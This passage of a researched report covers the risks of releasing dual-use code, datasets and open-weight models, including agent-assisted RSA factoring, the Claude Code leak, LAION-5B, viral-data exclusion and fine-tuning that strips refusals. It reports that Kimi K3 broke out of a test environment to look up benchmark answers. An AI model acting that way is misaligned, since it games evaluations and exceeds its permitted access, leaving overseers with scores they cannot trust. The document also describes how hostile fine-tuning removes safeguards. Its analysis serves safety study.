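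A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, so a GPU-year is far more computing than a core-year on an ordinary processor. Before the RSA-260 method was public, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should need roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

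CADO-NFS uses the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size. It first chooses polynomials that suit the number. It then sieves, searching for billions of relations among numbers with small prime factors. Finally, it combines these relations by solving an enormous system of equations, whose solution gives the primes. For RSA-260, the three stages took 643, 3,813 and 467 GPU-days.

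Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, which makes Devin, used the company's agents to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Lu estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice. The whole computation would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, although Lu ran it on spare capacity. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the next record in *RSA-896* (2026). According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude had adapted CADO-NFS and managed low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs between their regular tasks. At Lu's price per GPU-day, 30 GPU-years would cost about $925,000.

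Both engineers started with a working program and had to adapt it to different hardware, which did not require a new algorithm. Agents that replicate a paper have to build the program from a description. Starting with working code lowers the cost of adaptation but not the price of chips, so most individuals would still be unable to afford a similar attack.

The records don't show how much of the saving came from the agents. Both engineers worked at AI companies with large numbers of chips, and neither repeated the work without an agent. GPUs had also improved greatly since 2020. The results do show that a skilled person with an agent can turn old public code into something much more powerful. CADO-NFS's developers had released the code before either agent existed.

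Current encryption keys are still far too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. But Weis considers older 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPUs. This warning is useful to anyone who still relies on such keys, but it also helps well-equipped attackers choose targets.

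### What happens when a repository comes down

Most public code is on hosting sites, of which GitHub is the largest. GitHub's rules allow dual-use security research, including working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. They prohibit using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malicious software to victims. Because the rules depend on how people use the code as well as on what it can do, GitHub allows much dual-use code to stay.

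Even if GitHub removes a repository, copies may remain. Users may have forked it (copied it to their own GitHub accounts), downloaded it, or mirrored it on another site. GitHub can disable the forks, but it cannot remove the downloaded copies or the mirrors.

Anthropic ran into this problem after accidentally publishing the source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). An update included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes from which anyone could reconstruct the original program. The security company Trend Micro reported that users had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories within hours. Anthropic withdrew the update and sent GitHub copyright notices.

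GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), it took down the whole network because the network contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most forks infringed to the same extent as the original. gentic.news reports that most of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, acknowledged the mistake. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks.

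The leaked code stayed available despite the takedowns. Corsummit reports that mirrors appeared on decentralised hosting sites within minutes. One site, Gitlawb, carried a notice promising that the code would "never be taken down". A developer named Sigrid Jin also used an AI tool to rebuild the program's core design in Python within hours of the leak. Corsummit calls this a clean-room rewrite and argues that the copyright notices do not apply to it. A court might disagree, because the term normally describes work by people who have not seen the original, and this project grew out of a leak. Even so, a search for copied files would miss a program in a different language.

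Anthropic had advantages that a research team might lack. It owned the code, had not licensed others to copy the leaked version, and got quick action from the host. A team that has published dual-use code under an open-source licence has given recipients permission to copy it, so it generally has no copyright complaint against those who follow the terms. The team's best hope may be that few people have noticed the code. Claude Code was famous and thousands of developers wanted to see inside it, but a little-known repository may have few copies if its owner removes it early.

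## The dataset: withdrawal, exclusion and tiered access

A dataset takes more work to use than a program, but it allows uses that finished weights do not. People can train new models of any size and design on it. They can fine-tune someone else's model on it to add an ability the model lacks, including one that its developer deliberately left out. They can also search it for private, biased or illegal material, whereas an auditor who has only the weights must infer what went into a model from how it behaves.

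Datasets are as hard to recall as code. Users also crop, clean or label the contents and publish the result under another name. The original creators do not control these derived datasets and may not know they exist. Deleting the data also does not change the weights of models already trained on it.

### Face datasets that stayed in use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how much withdrawing a dataset achieves in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. From a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, they chose three for close study. Two of them, MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs) and DukeMTMC (video recorded on Duke University's campus), had gone offline in April 2019 after an investigation criticised how their creators had collected the images and how others were using them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available.

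The researchers listed the datasets and models derived from each original, then used a search engine for academic papers to find everything that cited any of them. Because a paper can cite a dataset without using it, Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which ones had used the data. The table shows the results for the two withdrawn datasets.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
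| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original still online | On two archive sites | None found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 would be roughly 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC. Some of those projects probably began before the withdrawal, but Peng and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list and could not see use outside published research.

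The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC dataset anywhere, yet people used its data more often in 2020 than they did MS-Celeb-1M. Most of them used derivatives, the most popular of which was a set of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original's labels.

The creators also did little to tell people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but not through an official channel. When both websites went down, the licence terms disappeared too. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It proposed a permanent page at the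 original download address, with the reasons for the withdrawal and instructions for anyone who still has a copy. Such a notice would help conference reviewers and careful researchers, but someone who wants the data for a harmful purpose could ignore it.

### LAION-5B, December 2023 to August 2024

LAION-5B was a much larger dataset, with about 5.8 billion entries. The non-profit LAION compiled it from public web pages for research on models that connect images with language. Each entry paired a caption with the web address of an image, so users had to download the images themselves. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed that they had trained on parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

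In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 1,008 of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION took down its datasets on the eve of publication, as Fortune (2023) reported, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (2024) describes the repair. Child-protection organisations and Thiel gave LAION lists of hashes, which are short codes that identify a file or an address without revealing it. LAION compared more than 16 million of these with hashes it had already computed for its own entries and removed the 2,236 links that matched, without needing to open any of the images. Many of the links were probably dead already, because the same organisations work to get such material taken off the web.

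In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion entries. Users had to give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. People with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing, but the fix reached only those who chose to do so. LAION had also removed tens of millions of legal entries as a precaution, so the comparison did not reveal which links were illegal.

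The recall was somewhat more effective than usual because the dataset stored links instead of images. Once a website deletes an image, old copies of the dataset no longer lead to it. But deletion does not affect anyone who had already downloaded the images, including the companies that had trained models on them.

Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. The day before LAION's release, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A researcher had recently asked Runway why the model was still public, but the company called the removal a planned retirement of old research models. Comfy-Org now hosts an identical copy of the model on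 its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page for testing older systems.

It is hard to know how many newer models depend on the original dataset, because developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data (*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026). Even removing every illegal image would not guarantee a safe model, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately (*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, 2025).

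LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, whereas outsiders can't check the private datasets behind most commercial models. Thiel's discovery supports this, since the dataset was open for an outsider like him to search. But he inspected it only after several companies had trained models on it. LAION also complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have given LAION time to remove the links before the report drew attention to them.

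### The viruses left out of Evo 2

A developer can also leave sensitive data out of a model's training set from the start. Biologists have done this with genomic language models, which learn to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. These models can estimate the effects of a mutation or propose new sequences. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), says the concern is about these specialised models, not off-the-shelf chatbots.

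Evo 2 is a large open-weight model of this kind. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data so that the public model would not help anyone design viruses that cause human disease. This limited what Evo 2 could do on release, but the excluded genomes remained in public databases, so users could still train the model on them afterwards.

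Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how much difference this made. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on public genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then compared both with the original on viruses that none of the three had seen.

The first copy became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on. It improved only slightly on unseen viruses, and its lead over the control was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the models could identify which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. The original and the control did no better than guessing. The first copy scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

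These results show that fine-tuning can partly reverse the effect of excluding data, but not that the fine-tuned model was dangerous. The researchers tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They also had no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so they couldn't tell how much of the missing ability had returned. They left some methods out of the paper and made the code available only on request.

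Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) separately tested whether fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses improved its performance on others. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, training on related viruses quickly restored performance on the type the developers had excluded. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert with an AI coding agent undid the exclusion in a weekend, though its researchers think the resulting risk is probably low because other public models already perform better.

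Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues provided the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained protein models from scratch, with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, so they could measure what the exclusion had removed before they tried to restore it.

Excluding viral proteins from the training data reduced the models' performance on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others, and the effect grew with model size. Models trained on the full data predicted the effects of mutations better as they got larger. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only about 36% as much on viral ones, with a plausible range of 13% to 60% for the viral figure. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the loss.

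Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. That figure leaves out the work of finding and preparing the sequences, which is small for proteins because most of the relevant data are public. The cost rose with model size, so excluding data might be a bigger obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that translates into an ability to cause harm. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, prepared data and fine-tuning code.

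If a developer excludes public data from a model's training set, an outsider who wants to add them back needs little more than the money for a short training run and the skill to carry it out. If the data were not public, the outsider would also have to obtain them. For a collection of genomes, that might mean copying someone else's files, but for measurements of how thousands of mutations change a virus, it would mean running a specialised laboratory.

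The experiments give mixed evidence about how broad such a restriction would have to be. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families, the models lost little performance on the others, which suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to predict it well. That favours narrow restrictions. But the Princeton result suggests that data on close relatives can substitute for data on a missing virus, and Maiwald and colleagues recovered part of the lost ability by fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. A rule that covered only a few named pathogens could therefore miss other data that give a model much the same ability.

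### Tiers for new pathogen data

At a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to develop biological weapons. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed a scheme for such controls with five Biosecurity Data Levels. It ranks data by what a model could learn from them and would apply only to newly created data. Several of the team had also worked on the Evo 2 test.

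| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity, with hardware keys and watermarked data |
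| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening, with the closest monitoring inside a secure environment |

The highest levels cover data that connect a virus's sequence to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that biology is too complex for a model to work out traits such as transmissibility from sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness without data on behaviour, and say the levels would need revision if such models became good enough.

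An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would propose a level for the data before collecting any. A committee at the institution or in the region would check the proposal by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. The organisation running a secure environment would check users' identities, approve both the researcher and the institution, and bind them to a data access agreement. Unlike many American research rules, the scheme would cover privately funded laboratories as well as those with government grants.

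In a secure research environment, approved researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY uses this approach for health records, and an American collection of COVID-19 patient data does too. For the most hazardous pathogen data, the operator would also forbid researchers to take out the weights of models trained there, which could carry much of the data's value. The arrangement gives the operator much the same control as a provider of hosted access has.

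### How controlled genomic data work today

Biologists already restrict some data, mainly to protect the privacy of the people it came from. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health decide who may use certain human genetic records. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their own proposal therefore includes deadlines and a right of appeal.

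Controlled access gives a repository more control than LAION had. The repository knows who has the data, and it can refuse further access or hold an institution to its agreement. But ending researchers' access does not remove copies they have already downloaded. The repository must trust them to delete the files and any derived datasets, and a model trained on the records may have spread further. Keeping the data in a secure environment avoids most of this problem, but existing environments have rarely been used for the large training runs that AI developers need.

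The American engineering-biology consortium EBRC (2026) warns that combining federal biological datasets without tiered controls would create a single target for attackers. Records that are harmless separately might together identify a patient or reveal how to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. The consortium sees these risks as a reason for managed access, which would let agencies connect their data more safely.

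### Objections from open science

The most direct objection to restrictions is that they would slow research that protects people from disease. Vaccine designers need viral data too, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the viral information in models could hold back vaccine design. Secure environments are also expensive, especially those with enough chips to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform, with usage fees covering some of the running costs, so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

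Supporters reply that most biologists would notice no change. *Bioinfohazards*, the Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu, estimates that the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data. But the burden would be uneven. A plant geneticist might never encounter the rules, while a virologist studying transmission could face them in almost every project.

Tiered access is harder to apply during an outbreak. A University of Virginia researcher who finds the case for tiers compelling still asks, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how they would have worked in the pandemic's first days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But early data are most useful before anyone knows whether an outbreak is significant, so the exemption would have to take effect within days, and a committee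 that needs months for a routine request is a poor model for deciding that quickly.

Experts also disagree about which data to restrict. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative supports tiers but considers it unresolved whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to broader biological data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that leading AI systems draw on all the data available, so excluding large amounts could put a model at a disadvantage. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter version of the proposal, published in *Science*, addresses this concern by recommending that governments restrict only a narrow set of data and regularly reassess it.

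Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that restricting a little data could allow more openness elsewhere, because developers would have less reason to withhold a model's weights if outsiders could not get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability. NTI's separate proposal for managed access to biological AI tools (2026) tiers access to the models instead. The choice matters to the many scientists who use open models but never handle dangerous pathogens, because data controls would not restrict their tools.

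This trade works only for abilities that depend on data nobody has published yet. The genomes that Black and colleagues used are already public and would stay public under the proposal. Until countries agree on basic rules, a laboratory outside the scheme could also publish measurements that another country keeps in a secure environment, and developers everywhere could then use them. Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to agree because none benefits from the spread of these capabilities, but they concede that reaching an agreement will be difficult.

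## The weights: what holding a copy allows

People who have a model's weights, unlike those with only its code and data, don't have to pay for a training run. They can run the model, change it and give it away without the developer's cooperation. Their main limit is hardware, and for the largest models that limit is still considerable.

### Copying the model and running it in private

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the 96 files and measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes. They fit on a two-terabyte drive, and downloading them at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. Every copy, including a copy of a copy, is exact and works as well as the original.

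Someone who loads the weights onto their own or rented chips can use the model unobserved. The developer can't check who is using the model or enforce its rules on use, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Honest users also value this privacy, which lets a hospital, for example, process patient records without sending them to another company. Solaiman and colleagues add that people who run a model themselves can keep using the same version, whereas a provider may change a hosted model without notice.

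Someone running a model privately can also leave out the external filter that surrounds a hosted model. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published companion filters for their open-weight models. These help businesses protect their customers, but users can choose not to run them.

### How much hardware a large model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculating:

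*Memory needed* = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the file stores each weight. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, an 8-bit weight one byte and a 4-bit weight half a byte. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

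In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 810 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 11 chips. Processing a text of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), takes another 123 GB, which brings the total to 12 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $300,000, excluding servers. Storing the weights at 8 bits reduces the requirement to eight chips.

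Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters. Its weights use a 4-bit format, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, so the file size increases by a smaller factor.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 2024 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Bytes per parameter | 2 | About 0.5 |
| Size of weights by the formula | 810 GB | 1,400 GB |
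| Size as downloaded | Not given | 1,561 GB |
| H100 chips in the worked example | 12 | 32 |
| Cost of those chips | $300,000 to buy | $64 an hour to rent |

The K3 download is larger than the formula predicts because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and because models usually keep some parts at higher precision. Solaiman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights do. For K3 that comes to about 1,870 GB, or 24 H100s. Hyperstack used 32 H100s across four servers.

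K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of these for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters take part in any one calculation. This saves much computation but no memory, since the next token may need a different 16.

The H100 is also poorly suited to K3. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, notes that the H100 can load 4-bit weights but has to convert them as it runs, which loses the speed that the format offers on newer hardware. The *Kimi K3* guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips as the minimum and recommends several machines for a service with real traffic. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* guide uses 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for a single copy.

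K3 needs far more computing power than a home computer has, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to run it. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips costs $1,536 a day. At that price, 178 years of rental would cost about $100 million, which is still less than developing a leading model from scratch.

Running K3 for a single user is still wasteful. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the cost at $0.08 per million tokens on GB300s that serve many requests at once. A single user who rented Hyperstack's setup and generated 50 tokens a second would pay about $356 per million tokens. The chips and workloads differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably comes from capacity that one person can't fill. It is therefore cheaper to use a very large open-weight model through a hosting company, which may be able to monitor requests. Avoiding that monitoring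 costs much more per token, unless the user has enough work to keep the chips busy, as an attacker running hundreds of agents would. A small model that fits on a personal computer can be run privately at almost no extra cost.

### Changing the model and passing it on

Once people have the weights, they can fine-tune them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training, so the ability to fine-tune may matter more than it used to. A recipient with the necessary chips and data can do such work as well as a developer can.

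Fine-tuning every weight takes more memory than running the model, since the training program stores extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. For Llama 3.1 405B, Solaiman and colleagues put the requirement at 3.25 terabytes, about four times the size of the weights. That would fill 41 H100s, which cost roughly $82 an hour in total at Hyperstack's rate. At the same ratio, K3 would need about 280 H100s. Cheaper techniques train only a small number of weights, sometimes with worse results, and most people who fine-tune large models have to use them.

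Compression further reduces the cost of the hardware needed to run a model, and users can rely on copies that someone else has compressed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that other groups had already published, so that the models would fit into the available memory. The software company Red Hat had compressed Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The DeepSeek copy takes up roughly a quarter of the space it would need at 16 bits. A model can therefore become easier to reuse after its release without the developer doing anything.

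Holders can also combine two related models by averaging their weights, which requires no further training and sometimes produces a model with abilities from both. They can connect a model to a search engine or agent software, and they can upload what they make for anyone to download.

Developers can't easily find out how far a model has spread or how people have modified it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Developers could try to trace their models with a watermark, an identifying signal meant to persist in the weights or the output, but tests suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, compression or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models, but doing this for all of Hugging Face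 would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods mostly assume that a model has a single parent.

The table puts these steps beside the cost of training.

| Step | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Download K3 | A two-terabyte drive and a few hours |
| Run | K3 on 32 rented H100s | $64 an hour |
| Leave out external filters | Any downloaded model | Nothing |
| Fine-tune lightly | A few thousand steps | Tens of dollars |
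| Fine-tune every weight | Llama 3.1 405B on 41 rented H100s | $82 an hour |
| Compress | Use someone else's 4-bit copy | Nothing beyond the download |
| Combine | Average two related models | Little, because there is no training |
| Redistribute | Upload to a model-sharing site | Usually nothing |
| Train from scratch | A leading general-purpose model | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

The figure for light fine-tuning is Casper and colleagues' estimate for attacks on safeguards. It probably refers to models much smaller than K3.

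### Why trained refusals do not last

Refusal training comes after the model has picked up most of its knowledge from trillions of tokens of general text, and is brief by comparison. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge largely in place. The change in behaviour is also shallow. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an account by the American AI company Thinking Machines of its release policy, cites research which found that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Because a developer needs only a little fine-tuning to instil refusals, somebody else with the weights can remove them with a little more.

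Researchers measure how long a safeguard lasts by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands, each step being one update to the weights. In the work that Casper and colleagues reviewed, hostile fine-tuning consistently undid even the best refusal training and unlearning (further training meant to make a model forget a topic) within dozens of steps. Teams that design safeguards specifically to resist tampering often report that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked such models, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

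Those two figures are closer than they look, because a training step usually covers several examples. There is still reason to trust the outside tests more, because the defences were trained against a narrow range of attacks and an attacker can choose a different one. The methods that survived repeated fine-tuning also tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers have little incentive to use them.

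Fine-tuning a model on harmless material, such as a shop's customer-service conversations, sometimes weakens its refusals unintentionally. Someone who wants an unrestricted text model rarely needs to make one, because thousands with deliberately disabled safeguards are already available for download. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

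Users also keep finding prompts that get around hosted models' refusals. Providers can respond when this happens, but the developer of an open-weight model has one chance to get the safeguard right. Casper and colleagues think no safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, so they think developers should aim to make tampering laborious.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could leave that knowledge out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with some viral genomes. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They filtered text on biological threats out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They then trained models on the remaining data and attacked them by fine-tuning.

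The filter worked in several stages and used less than 1% as much computing as the training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the filtered topics without harming their performance on unrelated ones. The models also withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while earlier defences had withstood several hundred at most. But the filter was crude and also discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien is one of Casper's co-authors, so their favourable summary of the study is not independent.

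Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker could run the thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that restoring the filtered ability in protein models cost at most about $80. Collecting the right text may be harder. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is, and only one attacker would have to overcome it, since they could then upload the result for others.

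Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge it can look up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer, it answered questions about biological threats well. Some unlearning techniques prevented this, but they stopped working once the model was tampered with. Many models can now search the web, and anyone running one privately can connect it to a search tool that nobody monitors. A model with no grounding in biology might search badly, as human novices do compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

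### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, its researchers assumed that attackers would tamper with the models and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web while training it on them by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

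The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. High is the level at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the capability available from open-weight models, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI published the original weights and kept the fine-tuned versions to itself.

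This was a more demanding test than checking whether a model refuses. OpenAI had better training software than most attackers do, and it gave the model web access, which makes data filtering less effective. But the study estimated the worst case as of August 2025, and people can keep working with those weights indefinitely. They may since have obtained better training methods or examples generated by stronger models. The comparison with other open-weight models is also limited because even a model that adds little to what is available can become part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

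Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported a tampering test, and none reported training meant to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without publishing it.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

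In 2026, Thinking Machines ran three kinds of test before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The first was a tampering test. In the second, the company's own staff examined dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it, and ordinary misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. The third was testing by four outside organisations with early access. For example, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

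For the third kind, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks, and Thinking Machines concluded that a release would probably add no material risk. Its post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were.

Testing a model that has only stopped refusing shows the capabilities it already has. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also trained their model to get better at the dangerous tasks, and an attacker with money and data could do the same to Inkling. Inkling's developer expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the most capable ones and it can no longer point to equally strong models that anyone can download.

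### The hacking data left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Neither gpt-oss nor Inkling was at the frontier of hacking ability when it came out. Moonshot faced a harder case in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving K3 much more post-training. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for breaking out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

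Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

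It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as Node.js and the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
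|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own scores. Cutting the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. An attacker who wanted a higher-scoring model could have downloaded DeepSeek's instead.

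Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in hacking, and it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The company published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other researchers can now test the released model, but they can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version.

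Fine-tuning would probably restore at least part of the missing ability, though Maier mentions no test of this. The released model already solves four tasks in five, and many security researchers publish accounts of the flaws they find, which an attacker could use as training data. Fine-tuning would cost more than in the biology studies because K3.1 Pro is larger.

### Why biology and hacking give different results

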